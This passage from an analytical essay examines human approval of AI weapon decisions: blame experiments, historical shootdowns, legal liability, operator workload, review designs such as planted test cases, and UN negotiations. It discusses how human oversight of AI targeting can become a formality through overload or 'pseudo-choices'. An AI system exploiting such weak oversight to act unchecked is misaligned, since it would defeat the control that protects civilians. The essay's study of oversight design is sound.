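How responsible operators feel is a poor guide to how much control they had. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to choose an action each time. An AI left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants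 could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejection could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", which give people a sense of choice without real influence. An operator with an "approve" and a "refuse" button could likewise feel fully responsible without having had time to choose sensibly between them.

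Military evidence is more limited. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. They reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* found that people rated their responsibility at 81% when they commanded another person and 82% when they commanded a robot, but at 56% when they only passed on orders. An operator who comes to see approval as passing on the machine's decision might also feel less responsible, and perhaps take less care.

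### How people divide blame between humans and machines

The best-known experiments concern cars. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described crashes in which a main driver and a backup driver shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver drove correctly until the backup driver wrongly intervened. In others, the main driver made a mistake and the backup driver failed to correct it.

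When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, and whether the driver was a human or a machine made no significant difference. When both made mistakes, participants gave the human 13 to 17 points more blame than the machine on a 100-point scale. The machine's score combined the blame for the car and for its manufacturer. Most of this difference came from leniency towards the machine. As the main driver, the machine received 68 points when its backup was another machine, but 57 when its backup was a human who had made the same mistake. The effect disappeared in a further study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

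These results support half of Elish's concept, because a human in the loop reduced the blame on the machine and its manufacturer. The experiment does not show that the human received more blame than they deserved. Deferral could divide blame more unevenly than Awad and colleagues found when both drivers made mistakes. A machine that refers a doubtful case to a human has arguably made no mistake, so a wrongful approval is more like the crashes in which only one driver made a mistake. In those crashes, the driver at fault received about 60 points more blame than the other driver.

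Other experiments have found that people put more blame on the human even when nobody knows who made the mistake. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which they told about 1,800 participants about a bank's lending team that had done something wrong, such as rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. Participants assigned a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 if the human's teammate was an AI than if it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. Their answers suggested that this was because they thought the AI had less freedom to act. Software that visibly hands its hard decisions to someone else might seem even less free, though nobody has tested this for weapons.

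This finding and the cadets' lower sense of responsibility with an AI can both be true, because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. Sharing a decision with an AI could reduce a person's sense of responsibility, but by less than sharing it with another human would.

People sometimes judge machines more harshly than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read about crashes caused by a single driver, and they blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that people judged an AI more harshly than the user who had given it a general instruction. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews this research and points out that the result depends on the comparison. A machine acting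 alone can attract more blame than a human acting alone, but it may attract less when a human shares control.

Blame also depends on the type of failure. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports that when a robot malfunctioned while carrying out a surgeon's plan and harmed the patient, 63% of answers blamed the manufacturer. When the robot made most or all of the decisions itself, 40% blamed the surgeon, 25% the manufacturer and 21% the hospital. As with the Therac-25, an obvious malfunction drew blame away from the human. When a weapon system defers to a human who wrongly approves an attack, there is no such malfunction to blame.

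In an experiment closer to war, Kneer and Christen gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story, in which a general sends an aircraft to bomb a factory and the pilot instead bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants held an AI pilot less responsible than a human pilot, but on average still rated its responsibility above the middle of the scale. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human. The total for general and pilot was about the same in both versions, so some of the blame had shifted from the pilot to the general. The story had no operator who approved the attack. Adding one would test whether participants would still shift blame to the general or would place it on the operator instead.

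Fear of blame could also encourage operators to approve strikes. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but endanger a child. Participants blamed a human pilot much more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed an AI about equally for either decision. An operator who expected superiors to react the same way would have a reason to approve doubtful strikes.

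### What happened after the three shootdowns

The real cases fit the concept less closely than the experiments do. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655 in 1988, US investigators attributed the mistake mainly to the crew's errors under stress and found that Aegis had worked as designed. Elish's concept would predict that explanation, but the navy did not punish anyone. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, rejected even a proposed letter of censure for one of the ship's officers. Captain Rogers stayed in command until 1989 and later received the Legion of Merit for his service on the ship. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.

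The official explanations of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns put much more weight on the system, including the software, the firing rules and the crews' training, than on the operators. The public record shows no court martial of anyone in either Patriot crew. So the operators did not serve as a crumple zone, at least officially. The people who designed the procedures faced no known penalty either.

Iran punished the people nearest the weapon. In April 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced the commander of the unit that shot down Flight PS752 to ten years in prison, and nine others to between one and three years. It found that the commander had fired without permission. Many of the victims' relatives dismissed the trial as a sham, and Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice a few months later. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the head of the Revolutionary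 Guards' aerospace force, had publicly accepted full responsibility in 2020 but kept his post. In October 2024 Iran's supreme leader gave him a medal for a missile attack on Israel.

The Iranian case comes closest to a moral crumple zone but is not a clear example. If the official account is true, the unit's commander broke a rule that would have saved the airliner, so he had more control than fits Elish's concept. The stronger complaint is that the court did not pursue those who left the airspace around Tehran open to airliners while expecting an American counterattack.

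The three cases show that punishments do not always match official explanations, but they are too few to establish how often militaries protect their operators. Investigators blamed the Vincennes crew's errors, yet the navy shielded the crew. The Pentagon also decided not to punish anyone for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. Militaries have reasons to shield operators, since those who expect prison for an honest mistake may hesitate to fire, and a trial could expose decisions made higher up. Shielding an operator is fair if that person had little control, but it does not hold anyone else to account, and for victims the greater danger may be that nobody answers for the mistake at all.

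### What criminal law requires

Criminal law partly explains why prosecutions are rare. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intended to target civilians. An operator who honestly mistakes an airliner for a bomber lacks that intent. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower bar in 2003, when it held that negligence was not enough but that recklessness, meaning that the attacker knew of the risk and accepted it, could be. National law can go further, as US military law does with offences such as dereliction of duty and negligent homicide.

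Deferral can make recklessness easier to prove. The operator saw a 60% probability that the aircraft was hostile, so a prosecutor could argue that they knew of a 40% risk of killing civilians and approved without looking. A defence lawyer could reply that the same score meant a 97% probability in the wartime mix, but only if the operator knew that at the time. The lawyer could also argue that the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and that very little is feasible in ten seconds. The prosecution has no equally convenient record of what the person who set the threshold knew.

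Commanders can be guilty because of their own orders, for example if they deploy a weapon knowing that it will hit civilians. They can also be guilty because of their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, this applies if they had effective control over those subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But a subordinate must have committed a crime. The weapon is not a subordinate, and an overloaded operator who made an honest mistake did not commit a crime, so this doctrine does not make the commander who created the overload liable.

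US officials often respond to such concerns by pointing to the role of human decision-makers. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, telling senators that "humans make decisions". Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where militaries can use AI in making them. A commander could therefore be formally responsible for thousands of approvals, with no rule on how closely to examine each one.

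### Whether responsibility stays with those in charge

Several philosophers and military writers think that senior people remain responsible despite these problems. Miller (2025) denies that autonomous weapons create a gap in moral responsibility. Miller argues that authorities who deploy a weapon they know or should know is unpredictable are responsible for the unjust harm it causes, and that designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. On this view, the people who chose the battery's threshold and staffing share the blame for the airliner if they could have foreseen the overload.

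This is a good answer to Sparrow, but it does not rule out moral crumple zones. Miller's claim is about who deserves blame, and an operator can still receive more than they deserve, as Elish describes. Shared responsibility may even make it harder to hold any one person to account, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the "problem of many hands". An engineer can blame the commander's staffing, and the commander can blame the engineer's threshold, but the approval is recorded under the operator's name.

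Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon through limits they set beforehand, even if nobody can intervene once it is in use. Someone who sets a thermostat controls a room's temperature without approving each burst of heat. If a colleague with a medical condition falls ill from the cold, the person who set the thermostat is responsible for forgetting that colleague. A commander who limits where, when and against what a weapon may attack likewise remains responsible for attacks within those limits.

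Applied to deferral, Wood's argument makes the threshold and the default part of the commander's control, provided the commander knew what they were and understood their effects. The argument is much weaker if the software's supplier set them and nobody explained them to the commander. Militaries could avoid this problem by naming the person responsible for each setting before they use the weapon. Even then, limits set beforehand cannot settle the cases that the weapon defers, because the operator decides those.

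Wood, who defends some fully autonomous weapons, also points out that an operator can press a button to release a weapon without understanding the weapon or the situation well enough to control it. Critics of military AI made a similar point at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing announcement, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, listed the erosion of meaningful human control among the concerns. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. One witness, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, warned against relying on an approval button. Wood and the critics disagree about whether a weapon needs a human in the loop, but they agree that a button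 press alone is poor evidence of control.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler goes further than Wood and argues that AI leaves the moral structure of command unchanged. Commanders have always relied on subordinates, weapons and reports that they could not fully check, and delegating a task has never removed their responsibility for it. Filler attributes any accountability gap to an institution's choice or neglect. Filler also separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a decision was made, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for it. The eight-second log entry provides some traceability, but it does not establish who should answer for the decision.

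Filler recognises the danger Elish describes. Senior leaders may treat AI as a "moral car wash", claiming they had too little knowledge or control, so that accountability concentrates on the people below them. Filler would insist on the old rule of command, under which a US Navy captain loses command if the ship negligently collides with another, even if the captain was asleep at the time. But such a rule protects operators only if institutions enforce it, and the navy did not enforce it against Rogers, who was awake and in charge when the Vincennes fired.

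## Ways to lower the costs of deferral

The people who choose a battery's threshold, staffing and default can lower the costs of deferral before any hard case arises. They can add operators, send them fewer cases, change how they review each one, or make a senior person accountable for the whole arrangement. Most of these changes reduce one cost but increase another. There are few public trials on weapon systems, so the evidence comes mainly from civilian experiments and the queueing formulas. The table applies those formulas to the battery at 24 deferrals an hour.

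| Change | Share of time operators are busy | Mean wait in line |
|---|---|---|
| None (one operator) | 80% | 8 min |
| A second operator | 40% | 23 seconds |
| Two such batteries share their two operators | 80% | 3.6 min |
| Half as many contacts | 40% | 1.3 min |
| At least one minute spent on every case | 89% | 14 min |
| 20 seconds of typing to justify every answer | 93% | 28 min |

### More operators

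Adding a second operator cuts the share of answers that miss the five-minute window from 61% to 12%. In about two-thirds of the remaining late cases, the examination alone takes more than five minutes, so a third operator would help little. If operators are right 84% of the time and the battery holds fire when the window closes, the second operator reduces total errors from 18% of contacts to 11%. A commander with one operator could reduce them to 13% by narrowing the deferral band to 14.5 cases an hour, so on an ordinary day adding the second operator lowers the error rate by only about two percentage points more than narrowing the band does.

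Raids are a better reason to add staff. The raid that produced 75 deferrals an hour would keep each of three operators busy 83% of the time. On a quiet day, each would be busy 16% of the time and might get bored and out of practice. Keeping two of them on call would help only if they could reach their consoles within minutes.

Extra reviewers may also be hard to find. Staffing one console day and night takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave, illness or training. An opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief reports that front-line units have 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and some as little as 30%. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Those losses are a poor guide to losses at air-defence posts further back, but the extra reviewers would have to come from the same population.

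The article also describes Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to validate, and raises the question of when that validation stops being a real check. At two minutes each, 12,000 reviews take 400 hours, which is a week's work for ten people. At ten minutes each, they would take 50 people. The real number would be higher because detections come in bursts and reviewers have other duties, but it would still be small for an army at war.

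Batteries can also share operators. If two batteries each have one operator and 24 deferrals an hour, pooling the cases cuts the mean wait from 8 minutes to 3.6 without new staff, because neither operator sits idle while the other has a queue. The share of late answers falls from 61% to 42%. However, pooling depends on a data link that an enemy can jam, and it helps least when both batteries come under attack at once.

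### Fewer contacts and a slower tempo

Before a mission starts, a commander can limit where and when a weapon operates and what it can target. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), lists limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. If such limits halved the battery's contacts, the mean wait would fall to 1.3 minutes and the share of late answers to 22%.

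The effect of limiting the system's area depends on how the commander limits it. If the system ignores everything beyond 60 km, the operator gets about one minute per case instead of five. Handing a sector to a neighbouring battery avoids that problem but adds to the neighbour's queue. A limit that mostly removes easy contacts barely shortens the operator's queue, because the software was already deciding those.

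Limits on target type reduce a different risk, that an object's use changes before the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The restriction would spare operators many questions about how an object is being used. It would not help much with the aircraft in the opening case, since a bomber is military by nature and the doubt is whether the aircraft is a bomber. The military drawback is that the weapon could not attack a commandeered lorry or a house used as a headquarters without some other form of human decision.

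Closing the airspace to civil flights, which Iran did not do before its forces shot down Flight PS752, removes protected contacts. But any airliner that strays in afterwards is in more danger. The software and an operator who minimises errors together attack 12% of protected contacts when half of the battery's contacts are protected, and 28% when only 5% are. If the battery still has 60 contacts an hour, mistaken attacks nevertheless fall from 3.6 an hour to 0.8, so the closure is worthwhile, provided that operators know about the remaining danger.

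A headquarters could also cap the number of attacks at what its reviewers can handle. If it had ten reviewers working eight hours a day and wanted half an hour of independent checking for each target, it could approve 160 targets a day. At that rate, reviewing the 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the Iran war would have taken more than six days, during which mobile launchers could have moved and commanders could have gone into hiding. Delay matters less for fixed targets, such as the compound that once included the Minab school. A cap that applied only to them would hamper the campaign less, though it would sacrifice some surprise.

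Time before an attack is useful only if somebody uses it to check the evidence. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a CNN report that, during the Iran war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship they believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the mistake. The report did not explain how the mistake was discovered, so the case supports leaving time for a check but does not show which check works.

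A cap is much less useful in air defence, because the attacker sets the tempo. When there is no time to review a case, the battery can only hold fire, and at 24 deferrals an hour that lets about seven lawful targets escape every hour. The UN draft's limit on autonomous engagements could even lengthen the queue, because a weapon that reaches the limit during a raid must either stop firing or refer contacts to the operator that it would otherwise have handled alone.

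### Better review

Designers can hide the software's recommendation until the operator has given an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others, which made people wait for the recommendation or ask for it. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. All three designs made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations than showing the recommendation and an explanation immediately. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so operators might press for their removal.

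The evidence from experts is less favourable. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

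This exchange is probably worthwhile for a weapon that defers selectively. The software's best guess is right in only 62% of cases in the narrower deferral band, so an operator who is right 84% of the time loses little by discounting it. The designer could withhold the guess and show only the sensor data, although the operator would need to know roughly how common protected contacts are. The same design could do harm in cases where the software is usually right.

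Minimum review times are a cruder measure. If the screen accepts no answer in the first minute, an operator cannot approve a case in eight seconds. At 14.5 cases an hour, this raises the mean wait only from 1.9 minutes to 2.2. At 24 cases an hour, it raises the wait from 8 minutes to 14, and a two-minute minimum would make the queue grow without limit. The rule is therefore practical only where the operator already has time to spare. It also does not ensure that the operator uses the minute to review the case, since an officer who had decided to approve every name on a list could simply wait.

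Requiring a second approval is more promising in theory. Suppose each operator wrongly approves 16% of protected contacts and wrongly refuses 16% of lawful targets, and the two make their mistakes independently. Both would then approve only 2.6% of protected contacts. At 14.5 cases an hour, that reduces wrongful approvals from about one an hour to one every five hours. But lawful targets also need two approvals, so wrongful refusals nearly double, from 1.2 an hour to 2.1. The second operator doesn't shorten the queue either, because both must handle every case, so a commander with one extra person has to choose between faster decisions and double-checked ones.

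Two people looking at the same screen seldom make independent mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues' *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) compared pairs with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. The pairs were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated directives and to miss problems the automation had not flagged. Training about automation bias reduced the tendency to follow wrong directives but not the tendency to miss unflagged problems, which is the kind of error officials have described in the Minab strike. A second reviewer is more likely to help if they have different information, for example if one person watches the radar while the other is on the phone to air traffic control.

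Medicine has tried second reviewers on a much larger scale. In 2008 Gilbert and colleagues published an English trial of 31,057 women whose mammograms were read by two people, by one person with computer prompts, or both ways. Two readers found 87.7% of the cancers, and one reader with prompts found 87.2%. Two readers called back 3.4% of the women for further tests, compared with 3.9% for one reader with prompts, so the second reader mainly prevented false alarms. The trial did not compare two readers with one unaided reader. Radiologists also have time to show a doubtful scan to a colleague the next day, while an air-defence crew has to decide sooner.

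Planted test cases are meant to make operators expect protected contacts more often. Airport scanners insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. A battery could do the same with simulated airliners. In the wartime mix, where 5% of deferred contacts are protected, adding 2.7 simulated airliners an hour would raise the protected share to 20%. An operator with a d′ of 1.5 who minimised errors and could not tell which cases were planted would then refuse 43% of protected contacts instead of 11%. The operator would also refuse 5% of lawful targets instead of 0.3%, and the extra work would raise the share of late answers from 27% to 34%.

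This calculation assumes that people adjust fully to the mix they see. Research on rare targets suggests that they adjust in this direction but not fully, and mostly when they get feedback. Feedback is easy to give on planted cases because the military knows the right answer. Planted cases also directly test for reflexive approval. An eight-hour shift would include about 22 of them, compared with about six real protected contacts.

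An operator might mistake a real airliner for a test. The system must also ensure that approving an attack on a simulated contact cannot launch a real missile, and it should stop inserting tests during a raid, when the operator has no time for them. But the habit of approving may be strongest during a raid, so the benefit of the tests would depend on how long the effect of earlier ones lasts, which exercises could measure.

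### A named commander and a useful log

These measures protect an operator only if someone has to explain why the queue was so long. A military could make one commander responsible for the threshold, the number of operators and the default, and require that commander to sign off on all three before the weapon goes into use. The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine similarly proposes a short statement, for each type of mission, of where humans stand in relation to the loop, why, and what the military gives up as a result.

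Accountability can improve decisions as well as apportion blame. In another laboratory study, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The experiment tested the people making the decisions, so it is a guess that accountability would also make commanders choose better thresholds. A badly designed rule could have the opposite effect. A commander who was accountable only for the software's mistakes would want to defer nearly everything, which would move the errors to the operator. The commander should therefore be accountable for total errors and for late decisions.

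Commanders would need records to do this. The log in the airliner example held a probability, a name and a time of eight seconds. Such a log should also record how many cases were waiting, how much of the window was left, what the screen showed, whether the operator could reach air traffic control, and who had last changed the settings. Commanders could then distinguish an operator who had four minutes and used eight seconds from one who had only ten seconds. The system can record nearly all of this automatically. Requiring operators to type a justification for each answer, even if it took only 20 seconds per case, would raise the mean wait at 24 cases an hour from 8 minutes to 28.

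Governments disagree about whether to require such records. In September 2026 the UN group debated a clause that would have made weapons "traceable". The United Kingdom explained that the term usually means being able to reconstruct an AI system's data and decision logic, rather than tracing an attack to an accountable person, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). At a later session, according to a UN transcript, Pakistan's delegate doubted that accountability was possible without traceability, while Israel called the standard unclear and supported a US proposal to delete the clause. The final report dropped the word, along with references to predictability, reliability and explainability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

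### Whether to defer at all

Some writers think the better remedy is to stop asking humans to approve certain attacks. The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine would reserve human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions. It defends Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a human approving each interception, arguing that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The limit on how quickly operators can answer supports this argument. If a raid produced 75 deferrals an hour, one operator could answer at most 30, and a battery that held fire on the rest would let many attackers through.

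The argument is strongest for targets like Octopus's. A mistaken interception would usually destroy an uncrewed drone, though falling wreckage could still hurt people, whereas the battery's mistake could kill everyone on an airliner. A case for automatic fire against small drones therefore does not apply to large aircraft, even if both are in the same raid. As Ramos argues, autonomy is also easier to defend in uncluttered settings than on a city street. According to the Lieber Institute, US diplomats similarly hold that a defensive counter-drone system may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) over a city.

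Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that there is little point in using a machine if a human reviewer repeats its work, and little point in having the reviewer otherwise. The article accepts that reviewers catch errors in some settings, and it draws its main examples from cyber defence, where it considers the stakes lower. Its argument overlooks reviewers who consult a source the machine lacks instead of repeating the analysis or trusting it. A phone call to air traffic control, for example, takes a minute and repeats none of the radar processing. The argument does apply to an operator who has no such source or no time to use it.

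Others want to redesign human oversight. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments must remain human. Summers points out that under British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a local population against the force that carried it out. No classifier's confidence score measures that risk, so a threshold based on the score would not send such a case to a human. Those cases would need a separate rule, such as deferring every target in a densely populated area, which would add to the caseload.

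The Lieber Institute's article likewise concludes that the flexible US standard needs support from minimum review protocols, more explainable systems and stricter control for high-risk functions, and that human judgment could become a formality without them. None of these proposals specifies how many cases one person may handle, which the battery's commander would need to know.

A third group wants to ban some weapons outright. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a serious risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) also asks for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. Deferral does not answer the ICRC's objection, because a machine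 may be confidently wrong about whether a soldier is surrendering and so never defer to a human. A ban could still increase the number of human decisions, because an army that wanted to attack the same people would need a person to select each of them. If the army simply added an approval button to a long list of names, it would replace the danger of autonomous targeting with the danger of reflexive approval.

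### What the UN talks have produced

Countries negotiate on these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. In its draft of December 2025, the UN group asked states to implement measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It did not specify the measures, though elsewhere in the draft it asked for understandable interfaces, guidance and training.

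The group revised that draft several times in 2026, and states were still disputing the wording the day before the talks ended. A newer version had replaced "as much as possible" with "feasible". The United Kingdom and Switzerland worried that this weakened the duty, the United States disliked both versions, and the chair dropped the qualifier. The United States also wanted the text to tie such measures to compliance with humanitarian law. Ukraine had argued for "must" instead of "should", because it regards reducing bias as part of the precautions that the law already requires before an attack. The chair kept "should" and left the paragraph for further discussion.

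The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but complained that Russia and the United States had weakened the text. Türkiye stated that it does not read the report as requiring constant direct human control, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. Selective deferral would fit that reading, since the operator directly controls only some of the attacks.

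The group's definition also leaves a large gap because it excludes software that only recommends targets. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The chair explained on 4 September that the definition depends on a system's capability, so the battery would count even if its crew approved every shot. Lavender and Maven only recommend targets, according to published descriptions, so a rule on automation bias in this text would not cover the systems that have caused most of the public concern about that bias.

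Many countries support stronger rules. On 29 October 2026, a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Fakti's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains.

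Before the convention's review conference met in Geneva in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a set of rules. On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while campaigners called it two more years of delay.

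Drafters could use the next two years to make the accord's language on automation bias more precise. Under the wording as of December 2025, a military could comply by giving operators a training course and then sending each of them 24 cases an hour. To rule that out, the accord would have to set a minimum time per decision or a maximum caseload, or at least require each military to set its own limits and test them in exercises.
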